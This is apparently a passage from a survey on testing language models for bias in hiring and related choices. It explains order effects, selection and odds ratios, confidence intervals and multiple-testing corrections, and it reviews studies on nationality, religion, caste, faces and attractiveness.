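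Showing a pair of candidates in both orders puts each candidate in each place once. With three candidates, reversing the order leaves the middle one in the middle. This matters because when Yin and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini three résumés, it favored the middle one at three of the four quality levels. The tester therefore needs to use all six orders, or at least rotate the list so that each candidate appears in each place equally often. Roy and colleagues ran all 24 orders of their four-candidate slates. Ten candidates can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, so rotation is the only practical choice.

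Averaging over both orders can still hide a real preference. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that scores option *a* at 5.0 and option *b* at 5.1 but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. With no randomness, the model always picks the first option, since *a* scores 5.2 against 5.1 when it comes first and *b* scores 5.3 against 5.0 when it does. Each option wins half the time, so the average shows no preference.

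If the value of the first option now varies randomly by up to 0.4 in either direction, *a* wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the time, so the preference becomes visible. Yin and colleagues call such a preference fragile because order can reverse it. They recommend asking repeatedly at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

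They tried this on choices between paint colours for a child's room, where biases about people could not interfere. In eight of twelve cases that looked like indifference, they found a statistically significant preference. They got similar results with résumés, including one that was 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as the one it was compared with. Letting the models declare a tie did not remove the order effects.

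Order mattered far more than sex in this study. When sampled with almost no randomness, GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate in the favoured position in 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, and picked the woman in 54.8%. In comparisons within one sex, it picked the candidate in the favoured position 93.6% of the time. Yin and colleagues chose résumés close enough in quality for order to matter, so the effect of order is probably larger here than an employer would see with ordinary applicants.

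They also found preferences for individual names. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons, or 64%, although both are common names for white American men. A test that compares one man's name with one woman's name can't distinguish a preference for one sex from a preference for one of those names. Rozado used 110 first names for each sex, so a few popular names are unlikely to have produced the overall gap.

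### Turning the choices into a measure

Suppose a tester has 200 matched pairs, with candidates X and Y in each, and asks for a forced choice in both orders. The model picks X 150 times out of 200 when X comes first and 90 times out of 200 when X comes second. The selection rate of group $g$ is

$$s_g = \frac{\text{number of candidates from } g \text{ whom the model selects}}{\text{number of candidates from } g \text{ whom it considers}}.$$

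X's selection rate is $(150 + 90)/400 = 60\%$, and Y's is 40%. The first-listed candidate wins 150 times when it is X and $200 - 90 = 110$ times when it is Y, which is 260 out of 400, or 65%. So the model has a preference for X and a larger preference for the first place. Testing only with X first would have shown X winning 75% of the time, and testing only with Y first would have shown Y winning 55% of the time.

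The selection ratio is then

$$\text{selection ratio} = \frac{s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}}} = \frac{0.40}{0.60} = 0.67.$$

This is below 0.8, the regulators' warning level under the four-fifths rule, which comes from American federal guidelines of 1978. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, give the example of an employer who shortlists 30% of one group and 20% of another, also a ratio of 0.67. They advise testers to name the group that loses out, because the law and any remedy concern that group.

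Regulators wrote the four-fifths rule for pools of applicants, and it gives odd results for forced choices. When two groups compete for one place, a higher selection rate for one means a lower rate for the other. If one group wins a share $p$ of the choices, the ratio of the two rates is $(1-p)/p$, which falls below 0.8 when $p$ exceeds 55.6%. Rozado's 56.9% gives a ratio of 0.76 and so fails the rule, even though the same models scored men and women almost equally.

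Passing the rule does not show that a model ignores group membership, either. Suppose the rates in a pass-or-fail test are 52% for X and 50% for Y, as in the half-point example above. The ratio is 0.96, which is above 0.8, but if the profiles match and the gap is not due to chance, the cue still changed some decisions. That is a sign of disparate treatment.

The selection ratio also depends on whether the tester counts acceptances or rejections. If a model passes 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.99. The model rejects 1% of one group and 2% of the other, however, and the ratio of those rates is 0.5. The odds ratio avoids this problem:

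$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{s_X/(1-s_X)}{s_Y/(1-s_Y)}.$$

In this example, the odds ratio is 2.02 for acceptances and the inverse of that for rejections. Not every study uses "odds" to mean this ratio. Rozado reports odds of 1.32, which is 56.9 divided by 43.1, but the formula above gives an odds ratio of 1.74 for the same data.

The log discrimination ratio is the natural logarithm of one selection rate divided by the other:

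$$\text{log discrimination ratio} = \ln\!\left(\frac{s_X}{s_Y}\right).$$

The log of the ratio between two groups' selection rates is 0 when the rates are equal, positive when the model favours group X and negative when it favours group Y. Opposite effects of the same size average to 0, whereas the plain ratios 2 and 0.5 average to 1.25 instead of 1. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a study of human employers, uses this measure under the name "log callback ratio" to compare occupations with different callback rates. The measure is undefined if the model selects nobody from one group.

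| Measure | Forced choice: 60% and 40% | Pass or fail: 52% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 20 points | 2 points |
| Selection ratio | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| Log discrimination ratio | 0.41 | 0.04 |

A gap that is small in percentage points can be proportionally large. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with human employers, the gap was only 3.2 points, but because callbacks were rare, the log ratio was 0.40, almost the same as in the forced choice here. It is best to report both rates so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

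### How certain the gap is

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. If the 400 choices in the worked example were independent, the standard error of X's 60% would be $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/400}$, or 2.4 points, and the interval would run from 55.2% to 64.8%. But the choices aren't independent, because they come from only 200 pairs and the two answers about each pair are related.

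To account for this, the tester treats each pair as one observation. Suppose the model picks X both times in 90 pairs, Y both times in 50, and whoever comes first in the other 60, which fits the totals above. X's share of the wins is then 1, 0 or 0.5 in each pair. These shares have a standard deviation of 0.41, so the standard error is $0.41/\sqrt{200}$, or 2.9 points, and the interval widens to between 54.4% and 65.6%. (If order had decided more of the pairs, the interval could have narrowed instead.)

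The selection ratio then lies between 0.52 and 0.84. The tester can be fairly confident that the model prefers X, but not that the ratio is below 0.8.

McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used for their pass-or-fail decisions, asks whether such a preference could be due to chance. It ignores pairs in which the two candidates fare equally well. If $b$ pairs favour X and $c$ favour Y, the statistic is

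$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 90 pairs for X and 50 for Y, it is 10.9, which chance would produce about once in a thousand tests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's changed answers, which split 953 to 443 in favour of white-sounding names, it is 186.

The gap in the pass-or-fail example is much less certain. With 200 pairs, rates of 52% and 50% mean that the model passed X 104 times and Y 100 times. Even if it changed its answer in only four pairs, all in X's favour, chance would make all four changes go in the same direction 12.5% of the time. This is the exact calculation that Yashwant and colleagues use instead of the formula when fewer than 25 pairs change. A tester needs at least six changed pairs for significance at the 5% level, even if they all go in the same direction.

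Rozado's first study wrongly compares the 56.9% of decisions that chose the woman with the 43.1% that chose the man as if they came from two separate samples, when every choice of a woman is also a rejection of a man. This gives a test statistic of 34, while counting each decision once would give about 24. With 30,690 decisions, the result is significant either way. In a small test, the same mistake would turn a statistic of 1.5, which is not significant at the 5% level, into 2.1, which is.

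Repeating the same question improves the estimate of how the model answers that question, but it adds little information about other candidates. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* handles this well by scoring each profile three times and using the average. If a tester asks about $n$ pairs $m$ times each, and the answers to one pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of observations is

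$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 200 pairs are each run five times and answers to the same pair have a correlation of 0.9, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 217 independent ones. Repeats are still needed at temperature zero, because answers can still vary slightly.

Answers can also be related because they share a job, a name or a basic résumé. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* therefore clusters its standard errors by job advertisement. A simple way to account for shared jobs when testing a language model is to use the bootstrap. The tester draws whole jobs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, then recalculates the gap. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A large number of requests can give a false impression of precision. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example,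 made 40,726 requests, but their hiring profiles all came from 12 basic résumés.

A subset of a balanced test can easily become unbalanced. When the researchers reworded the instructions and repeated part of the hiring test, the groups received different résumés, and Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower out of 5. When the researchers compared the groups on the same résumés, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points.

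### Correcting for many tests

A study of several groups, jobs and models produces many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. With 36 independent comparisons and no real bias, the probability of at least one result significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{36}$, or 84%.

Rozado, Vohra and Ravikiran, and Yashwant and colleagues all use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The tester sorts the p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce each result, from smallest to largest. With $m$ comparisons, the tester finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and counts the first $k$ results as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of these findings should be false. If only one of 36 comparisons is significant, its p-value must be 0.0014 or less.

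The correction can change the conclusion. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, Black applicants scored 0.047 points out of 5 higher than white applicants, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. This advantage would be significant on its own, but it was not significant after the correction. Vohra and Ravikiran don't treat it as zero, because it appeared in four of the five models.

A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Yashwant and colleagues, who work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a ranking system that scores how well a résumé matches a job, on a scale from 0 to 1. Describing the candidate as an older woman with a disability raised the score by 0.007. The increase was significant after correction but well below the 0.02 they had decided in advance to tolerate. Setting the limit beforehand matters because a tester who sees the results first can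 choose a limit that gives the desired verdict.

### Checking that the test can detect a bias

A model may show no gap between groups only because it can't judge candidates at all, which *Fairness Is Not Enough* calls an "Illusion of Neutrality". The tester should include some candidates who are clearly better or worse than others and check that the model notices. Yashwant and colleagues add unqualified candidates for another reason. A system that raises the score of everyone in one group would never harm that group's qualified candidates, but it would push forward unqualified ones.

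It also helps to plant a bias of known size and check whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their rankings of patients in medical triage. When they planted a difference of 0.50, they recovered 0.48, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.62. When they planted 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, which includes zero. Their test could reliably find planted differences of 0.25 or more, but the effects in dispute were smaller.

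This exercise checks the statistics, but not whether the model would react to the cue. To check the whole procedure, a tester could secretly instruct the model to slightly prefer X and see whether the final report shows that preference.

If the test passes these checks and still finds no bias, the tester can state how large a bias it rules out. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to rule out any penalty of 0.067 places or more in a ranking, because an earlier study had reported one of that size. After adding 12,000 candidate placements to their hiring test, they could rule out any penalty above 0.052 places. They could not do the same for lending or triage, where the tests were less precise.

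*Minimal But Conditional (2026)* combines a check of this kind with an attempt to provoke bias. The study first confirmed that three current models responded to real differences in quality between résumés. It then weakened the candidates, made the instructions more casual and added language about "culture fit", changes that might increase the effect of any prejudice. The effects of race and gender were very small and stayed small, which is stronger evidence of little bias than a single null result under ideal conditions.

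The models preferred candidates who appeared more experienced, which could have been mistaken for bias against younger people. Most of this preference came from how the researchers built the résumés, but a modest effect remained when the instructions were casual. A tester should therefore use the employer's actual instructions, since a more carefully worded prompt might eliminate the preference.

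## What models do with nationality, religion and caste

Language models can show strong preferences between nationalities when they know little else about the people. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's own CV with only one of two people. The two people had the same academic rank, from undergraduate to tenured professor, and the prompt gave each person's country. One came from one of 80 countries in the Global South, a loose term for developing countries, and the other from one of 32 in the richer Global North. Every pair of countries appeared in both orders for each item and rank, for a total of 307,200 requests.

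The three large commercial models favoured the person from the Global South, while the two small open-weight models favoured the one from the Global North. The first two columns of figures below are medians across the twelve combinations of item and rank, and the third is the average over both orders. The last column gives the estimated share if both people came from equally rich countries.

| Model | South listed second | South listed first | Both orders | At equal income |
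|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n | 2.3% | 20.4% | 14.9% | 11–13% |

Llama and Gemma picked the first-listed person about 95% of the time when that person came from the Global North. When the first-listed person came from the Global South, Llama picked them 55% of the time and Gemma 25%, so order can't explain the whole preference for the Global North. But order affects Llama so much that a test that always listed the Global North first would have shown it almost never picking someone from the Global South.

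The preference appeared only when the model had to turn someone down. In a pilot, the researchers showed each model one request at a time, and every model approved every request, whatever the country.

### Region or national income

A preference for the Global South could be a response to the region or to poverty. AlDahoul and colleagues could separate the two because their list of Global South countries, from the education policy network NORRAG, includes rich ones such as Qatar and Singapore. They fitted this equation to each model's choices:

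$$\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a + b\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{G_S}{G_N}\right) + c \times \text{order}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of picking the person from the Global South, and $G_S$ and $G_N$ are the two countries' GDP per person. When the incomes are equal, the logarithm is zero, and the order term averages to zero over the two orders, so only $a$ remains. If a model favoured the Global South as such, $p$ would still be above 50% when the incomes are equal.

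For Claude it was 48%, with a confidence interval from 36% to 59%, so Claude showed no visible regional preference. Gemini kept a weak one, at 60%, and GPT-4o leaned the other way, at 35%. In a related analysis of the same three models, people from a Global South country ten times as rich as another had nine to ten times lower odds of being selected. Someone with a 90% chance of selection would therefore have about a 50% chance if their country were ten times as rich. Ethiopians, Rwandans and Ugandans won nearly every comparison, while people from Qatar and Saudi Arabia usually lost.

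The equal-income figures are less certain than the overall ones. The Global South country was richer in only 6.3% of comparisons, so the estimates depend on a small part of the data and on the equation having the right form. Still, the large models picked the person from the Global South only 38–44% of the time in those comparisons, which is consistent with the estimates. Income may also be a proxy for related factors, such as poorly funded libraries or political instability.

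Income had little or no effect on Gemma and Llama. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that these models follow the regional label, but a country's research reputation may fit Gemma's choices better. Gemma picked people from the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom 99% of the time, but people from Monaco, which is also in the Global North, only 30% of the time. When asked to classify countries, Gemma put China and several Gulf states in the Global North, yet picked their citizens in only 4–12% of comparisons. The two small models' stated reasons also mentioned strong academic traditions and established networks.

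The large models cited scarce resources and barriers to access in a candidate's country as reasons for their choices, so these preferences are mostly not implicit in the sense used in this report. Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of requests, typically explaining that a choice based solely on nationality would be discriminatory, but it made such choices in almost all the others. It declined more often when the person from the Global North came first (5.7%) than when they came second (1.0%).

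These preferences may not appear in hiring. AlDahoul and colleagues accept that need may be a defensible way to break a tie, but while it is a reasonable argument for giving someone a free article, it is a poor one for giving them a job. The large models' preference for the Global South was weakest when the item was the professor's CV, and it nearly disappeared there when both people were tenured professors. The study also used only one wording for each item. The models were told to analyse both people and avoid arbitrary decisions, which may have led them to base their choice on the only detail that differed.

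### Country as one detail among many

In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) tested how much nationality counts alongside other details about an applicant. They had two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, act as US immigration officers. Each model chose between two invented applicants 10,000 times, with nine details varying at random, including country, education, English and occupation, and whether the applicant had a job waiting. The political scientists Hainmueller and Hopkins had earlier run the same experiment with people, so the models' choices can be compared with human ones.

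Because the details vary independently, a statistical model can estimate how much each one contributes. Every detail has a coefficient, and an applicant's total $V$ is the sum of these. The probability of choosing applicant A over applicant B is

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

Mao and Zhao set India's coefficient to zero and measured the other nine countries against India. The table shows their coefficients converted into the chance that an applicant from each country beats an otherwise identical Indian applicant. An asterisk marks a significant difference from India at the 5% level.

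| Country | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55%* | 61%* | 57%* |
| France | 52% | 57%* | 48% |
| Poland | 53% | 58%* | 58%* |
| Mexico | 51% | 47% | 44%* |
| Philippines | 52% | 49% | 54% |
| China | 47% | 50% | 49% |
| Sudan | 42%* | 48% | 58%* |
| Somalia | 43%* | 46% | 53% |
| Iraq | 35%* | 48% | 59%* |

Mao and Zhao report that most country coefficients were not significant and infer that nationality was not a major factor. Three of the nine coefficients were significant for GPT-3.5 and five for GPT-4, so the first claim holds only for GPT-3.5. The coefficients also compare each country only with India, which hides larger gaps between other pairs of countries. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would choose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Mexican about 65% of the time, and GPT-3.5 would choose a German over a Somali about as often.

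Country was nevertheless one of the least influential details. About 99% of the time, GPT-4 would choose an applicant with an American job contract over an otherwise identical one who planned to look for work after arriving. Nationality would therefore seldom decide between applicants who differ in a detail that influential, but it could often decide between close competitors.

When Mao and Zhao interviewed both models about their decisions, GPT-3.5 answered that country of origin generally matters less than education or skills. Yet both models rated Germany and France favourably for their stable economies and Poland lower for its weaker one. They also suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional security checks.

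The models' choices only partly followed these judgements. Both models favoured Polish applicants over Indian ones, and GPT-4 favoured Iraqis and Sudanese, whom the human participants had marked down. A tester who read only the interviews would have expected GPT-4 to penalise Iraqis. But the interviews are weaker evidence than the choices, because Mao and Zhao quote them without counting how often each answer came up.

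Rozado summarises two earlier studies that are closer to employment. In 2023, Salinas and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA consistently suggested low-paying jobs for Mexican workers. Choosing among applicants is a different task, though, and a model that suggests jobs badly could still do it fairly. In 2024, Lippens had ChatGPT rate CVs and found more discrimination by ethnicity than by gender, mainly for jobs with good conditions or high language requirements. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

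### No common ranking of nations

These studies found no consistent ranking of nations. In AlDahoul and colleagues' test, the three large models ranked nations similarly, but the two small models reversed the order. In the immigration experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favoured Germany and Poland but otherwise had little in common, and their coefficients for the ten countries have a correlation of only about 0.2. GPT-4's preferences don't follow national income, since Germany and Sudan both did well and Mexico did badly.

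*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) found more agreement in a different task. Models chose among the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council for eight of the council's functions. Every model ranked China higher than an unbiased baseline for six of the eight, and ranked the United Kingdom lower for at least six. But a model that favours China as a state may not favour Chinese job applicants.

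The order in which a single model ranks countries can also change with the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared countries on traits from life expectancy to "better vibes". A model from the French company Mistral strongly preferred the United States on life expectancy, but less clearly on culture. It also preferred Australia on life expectancy, but not on culture. An employer therefore can't look up which nationalities a model favours, and has to test the model on the decision it plans to delegate, using the nationalities in its own applicant pool.

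### Speech style and identity in interviews

Models can also score candidates from two countries differently when given neither their names nor their nationalities. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded video interviews with 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. Everyone answered five general questions, such as "Tell me about yourself". The researchers transcribed the answers automatically and replaced names, cities and organisations with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

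The Indian transcripts had median scores between 2 and 2.75, and the British ones between 2.75 and 3.25. The gap was significant on all four measures for GPT-4o and on all but self-promotion for Gemini. From the test statistics, we calculate that a randomly chosen Indian transcript scored higher on hireability than a randomly chosen British one 24% of the time with GPT-4o and 20% with Gemini, counting ties as half. The figure would be 50% if the two groups scored equally.

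Some of this gap could come from measurable features of the language. Both models scored only the text, and transcripts with longer sentences or simpler words tended to score lower. Rao and colleagues adjusted for sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and how often the speaker hedged or sounded certain. After this adjustment, British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling.

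The researchers then took 50 of the Indian transcripts and made eight versions of each, using names that varied by gender, region (North or South India) and caste. GPT-4o scored all 400 versions. Neither region nor caste had a significant effect on any of the four measures.

The experiment supports the conclusion that GPT-4o penalises the way Indian candidates speak, but it doesn't establish that the model ignores who they are. Every name in the second test was Indian, so the test can't show whether the same answers would have scored higher under a British name. With 50 transcripts and one model, it could also have missed a small effect.

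The first test has a bigger problem, because the transcripts were not matched pairs. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to describe. Everyone in the British group also spoke English as a first language, and the transcription software may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Even a recruiter who didn't know the participants' nationalities might have preferred the British answers for their content.

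To separate these explanations, a tester could write each answer in both Indian and British English, keeping the experience and examples the same, and present each version under an Indian name and a British name. Comparing the two wordings under the same name would show any effect of style, which deleting names would not remove. Comparing the two names with the same wording would show any effect of identity.

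### Religion

Concern about religious bias began with stereotyped associations, such as GPT-3's tendency to continue a sentence about two Muslims with violence. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tests whether newer models also treat Muslims worse in decisions, including hiring. In the hiring test, a model scores a short CV from 1 to 5 for a project manager's job in technology. The candidate has enough experience and has led a successful launch, but lacks a certificate that the employer prefers. A score of 3 or 4 would be defensible, so bias could affect which one the model gives. Only the name changes between versions, to suggest that the candidate is Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular.

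The paper describes its numbers as "illustrative placeholders" and its charts as awaiting experimental replication. These numbers include a hiring gap of 10 to 21 percentage points against Muslim candidates across several models. Because the gap was not measured, it can't be cited as evidence that models discriminate against Muslim applicants.

The planned measure would also need care with real data. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes the average absolute difference between the two versions:

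$$\Delta = 100 \times \text{average of } \left|s_{\text{Muslim}} - s_{\text{control}}\right|.$$

An unbiased model that gives every candidate a 3 or a 4 at random would have a $\Delta$ of 12.5, because half of the pairs would differ by one point, which is 25 points on the new scale. Averaging five answers for each version before comparing them would only reduce $\Delta$ to about 6. Random variation looks like bias here because taking the absolute value stops differences in opposite directions from cancelling out. The signed difference, which Mohammad and Sheikh also plan to report, is a better measure because it would average zero for this model.

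The design also relies on names, which suggest ethnicity as well as religion, and it is hard to think of a name that identifies someone as secular. Tan and colleagues' Singapore experiment has a similar limitation, because the candidates who volunteered at a mosque also differed from the other groups in languages and hobbies.

Devos, Lippens and Baert (2026), in *Religion Versus Religiosity*, show how to separate religion from ethnicity, although they tested people rather than language models. They asked 177 professional recruiters in Belgium to rate four invented school-leavers each for a vacancy at the recruiter's own organisation. Each candidate had a Belgian, Polish or Turkish name. The profile could show volunteering at a Catholic church, a mosque or an ordinary community organisation. This varied independently of whether the name was Belgian, so a candidate with a Belgian name could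 volunteer at a mosque. The photograph could include a religious sign: a cross pendant for Christians, a headscarf for Muslim women or a beard for Muslim men.

Religious volunteering lowered the recruiters' willingness to invite a candidate by 0.68 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with secular volunteering. There was no significant difference between volunteering at a church and at a mosque. The recruiters expected colleagues to be less willing to work with religious volunteers, but did not see the volunteers as less diligent.

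Neither the religious signs in photographs nor the religion signalled had a significant effect. These null results are imprecise, partly because the researchers recruited fewer than the planned 205 people. The estimated effect of a visible sign was −0.27 points, and its p-value implies an interval from about −0.7 to 0.2, so a penalty as large as the one for volunteering is still possible. Devos and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments that found substantial penalties for Muslim applicants from ethnic minorities, so the two faiths may not be treated equally elsewhere.

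Among these recruiters, a church volunteer and a mosque volunteer did equally well, but both did worse than a candidate with secular volunteering. A tester who compared only the first two would have missed the penalty for both. A test of a language model therefore needs a third version, with an equally demanding activity that has no religious link, to distinguish a preference for one faith from a reaction to any sign of faith.

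*MIRAGE* provides no measured hiring gap, so these studies give no basis for ranking religions by how models treat them. The Belgian results don't provide one either, because a model may not share human recruiters' preferences. For instance, GPT-4 treated Iraqi applicants in the opposite way from how people treated them in the same experiment.

### Caste

Caste is a system of hereditary social groups, and India's constitution protects the groups it calls Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. Roy and colleagues tested whether surnames associated with these groups affect the scores that four open-weight models give to résumés for Indian jobs. They made 80 versions of each résumé, using Indian first names for men and women and surnames from either the protected groups or a comparison set. They chose the surnames with the help of India's 2011 caste census. Neither the scores nor the shortlisting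 decisions differed significantly between the two surname groups.

Scores for the same résumé sometimes differed widely between individual names. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from an IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 under Pooja Nadar, a name they had classed as protected, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Both names had scored 85 with the full résumé. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a surgeon's weakened résumé 30 under Rahul Damor, also classed as protected, and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. But Nemotron-3-Ultra gave a legal résumé a higher score under the protected name, with 78 for Sneha Yadav and 55 for Sneha Jha.

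The researchers found these examples by searching the results afterwards. Among thousands of scored résumés, some pairs will differ sharply by chance, so the examples are not evidence of caste bias. Such gaps could still matter to the candidates, so a tester who finds one should score both versions many more times to see whether it persists.

The models did not score the protected groups lower on average. This null result is more informative because the study also found differences between groups of names from American records in one model, Nemotron, which shows that the study's method can detect an effect of names. However, the four models underrepresented the protected groups when asked to invent names for people in various occupations. Surnames from these groups made up only 8–11% of the results, compared with about 29% of India's population.

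*Invisible Filters* also found no effect of caste in a test of GPT-4o that used interview transcripts instead of résumés. Rao and colleagues suggest that models may not pick up such subtle signals from names alone.

By contrast, Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 working paper by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often. The studies used different models, names and tasks, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. A useful next test would replace the surname with a cue that leaves little doubt about caste, such as a scholarship reserved for Scheduled Caste students, and compare it with an equally competitive scholarship open to everyone.

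## What models do with faces and other signs of appearance

Vision-language models will choose between job candidates based only on their faces. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, showed four models pairs of computer-generated faces and asked which person to hire as president of a large Midwestern university, whose technology startup to invest in, and who should manage a retirement portfolio. People tend to see one face in each pair as more competent. GPT-4o picked that face in 75% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 87%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 89% and GPT-5 in 97%.

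The models had no good reason to choose between candidates by their faces. According to research reviewed by Lehr and colleagues, the impressions of character that people form from a very brief look at a face have little or no basis in fact.

### Hiring from a face alone

The experiment uses an existing scale of perceived competence. To build it, psychologists asked people to rate many faces, then used a statistical model to find which features of shape and texture correlated with high ratings. They could then make a face look more or less competent. Lehr and colleagues made three pairs of versions from each of ten such faces, with the versions in a pair 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on the scale. The difference is easy to see at 6, but the versions look much alike at 2.

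Each model judged every pair six times for each of the three decisions, and each face came first in half of the trials. The table shows how often each model picked the competent-looking face.

| Model | All pairs | 6 apart | 4 apart | 2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 87.0% | 88.3% | 96.1% | 76.7% |
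| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% | 100% | 98.9% | 69.5% |

The study's significance tests treat the roughly 540 trials per model as independent, although the trials reuse the same ten underlying faces. The result holds even if each face is counted only once. At the two larger gaps, GPT-5 picked the competent-looking version of all ten faces every time. If it had no preference, it would favor that version for all ten faces in about one in a thousand tests.

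All four models were least consistent when the faces were most alike. When the difference was smallest, GPT-4o's decisions were no better than chance, even though it could detect the difference. Asked directly which person was more competent, it picked the expected face in 70% of these pairs. GPT-5 picked the expected face 84% of the time when asked about competence and 91% when asked for a decision.

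People also see the competent-looking faces as more masculine, so part of the apparent preference for competence may be a preference for masculine features. This would run against Rozado's finding that models favour women's names, and a test that used only names would miss it. Lehr and colleagues did not vary apparent competence and masculinity separately, so it is unknown how much masculinity contributes.

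### Comparison with people

Lehr and colleagues had no human choices between these faces, so they estimated those choices from ratings. In an earlier study, people had rated each face's competence from 1 to 9. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, a model from 1927, converts such ratings into the probability that people would choose one face over another. In its simplest form, the law is the formula given earlier for forced choices, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two faces' average ratings and $\sigma$ is the spread of the ratings around those averages.

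By this method, people would pick the expected face as more competent about 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. From the smallest difference between faces to the largest, the human figure rises only from 60% to 64%, while GPT-4o's rises from 70% to 98%. One reason is that people often rated the most extreme faces as less competent than more moderate ones, whereas GPT-4o rated the extreme ones highest.

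This doesn't show that GPT-4o has a stronger preference than a typical person. People disagree about faces, which increases $\sigma$ and pulls the estimate towards 50%. GPT-4o's answers all come from one model and vary much less. The same problem affects a second comparison, in which GPT-4o rated some of the faces from 1 to 9. A face's position on the competence scale explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and under 4% of the variation in people's ratings. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's greater uniformity could account for some of the difference. They compared GPT-4o with people only on judgements of competence, so there is no human benchmark for the hiring decision.

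Uniform judgments of faces matter to applicants, however, because a candidate who applies to ten employers that all use the same model could lose out at every one. If recruiters disagree about faces, a candidate whom one dislikes may do well with the next.

### Attractiveness

*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested how attractiveness affects the judgments of seven open-source vision-language models. The researchers used photographs of 462 people with neutral expressions and identical clothes, and applied a beauty filter from a popular selfie app to each one. Human raters found 96% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. The researchers gave the models one photograph at a time and asked them to choose between two answers in each of 91 scenarios, such as whether the person was confident or insecure. They varied the order of the answers.

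None of the scenarios asks whom to hire. The closest are 39 that ask which of two jobs fits the person, such as doctor or nurse. On average across the models, the filter significantly changed the answers in 79% of the job scenarios and 87% of the others. The effect was most common in 33 scenarios that offered a good trait and a bad one. The filter made a significant difference in 93% of these, and nearly always made the good trait more likely. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures than its tables, from which these come.)

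These percentages show how often the researchers detected an effect, not how large it was. The job results also don't show that attractive people get better jobs, because in many of the pairs, such as cleaner and security guard, neither job is clearly better. The trait results measure associations rather than decisions about candidates.

The filter may change more than attractiveness, since Gulati and colleagues note that such filters also make people look younger and make faces of different races look more alike. In all seven models, the filter affected answers about women more than answers about men, so a tester should report its effect separately for each sex. Sex mattered more often than the filter in the 19 job pairs that involve gender stereotypes. The models' answers differed between men and women in 93% of these, always in the stereotyped direction, while the filter changed answers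 in 74%.

### Clothes, expression and background

Candidates can choose their clothes and the setting for a photograph, though they can do little about the shape of their faces. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) looked for changes to such details that make a model more likely to pick a candidate. They told an image-editing model to make the people in 100 synthetic pictures more appealing for a job without changing their identities. They then refined the edits automatically by having a model compare versions and explain what would have made it choose the one it rejected.

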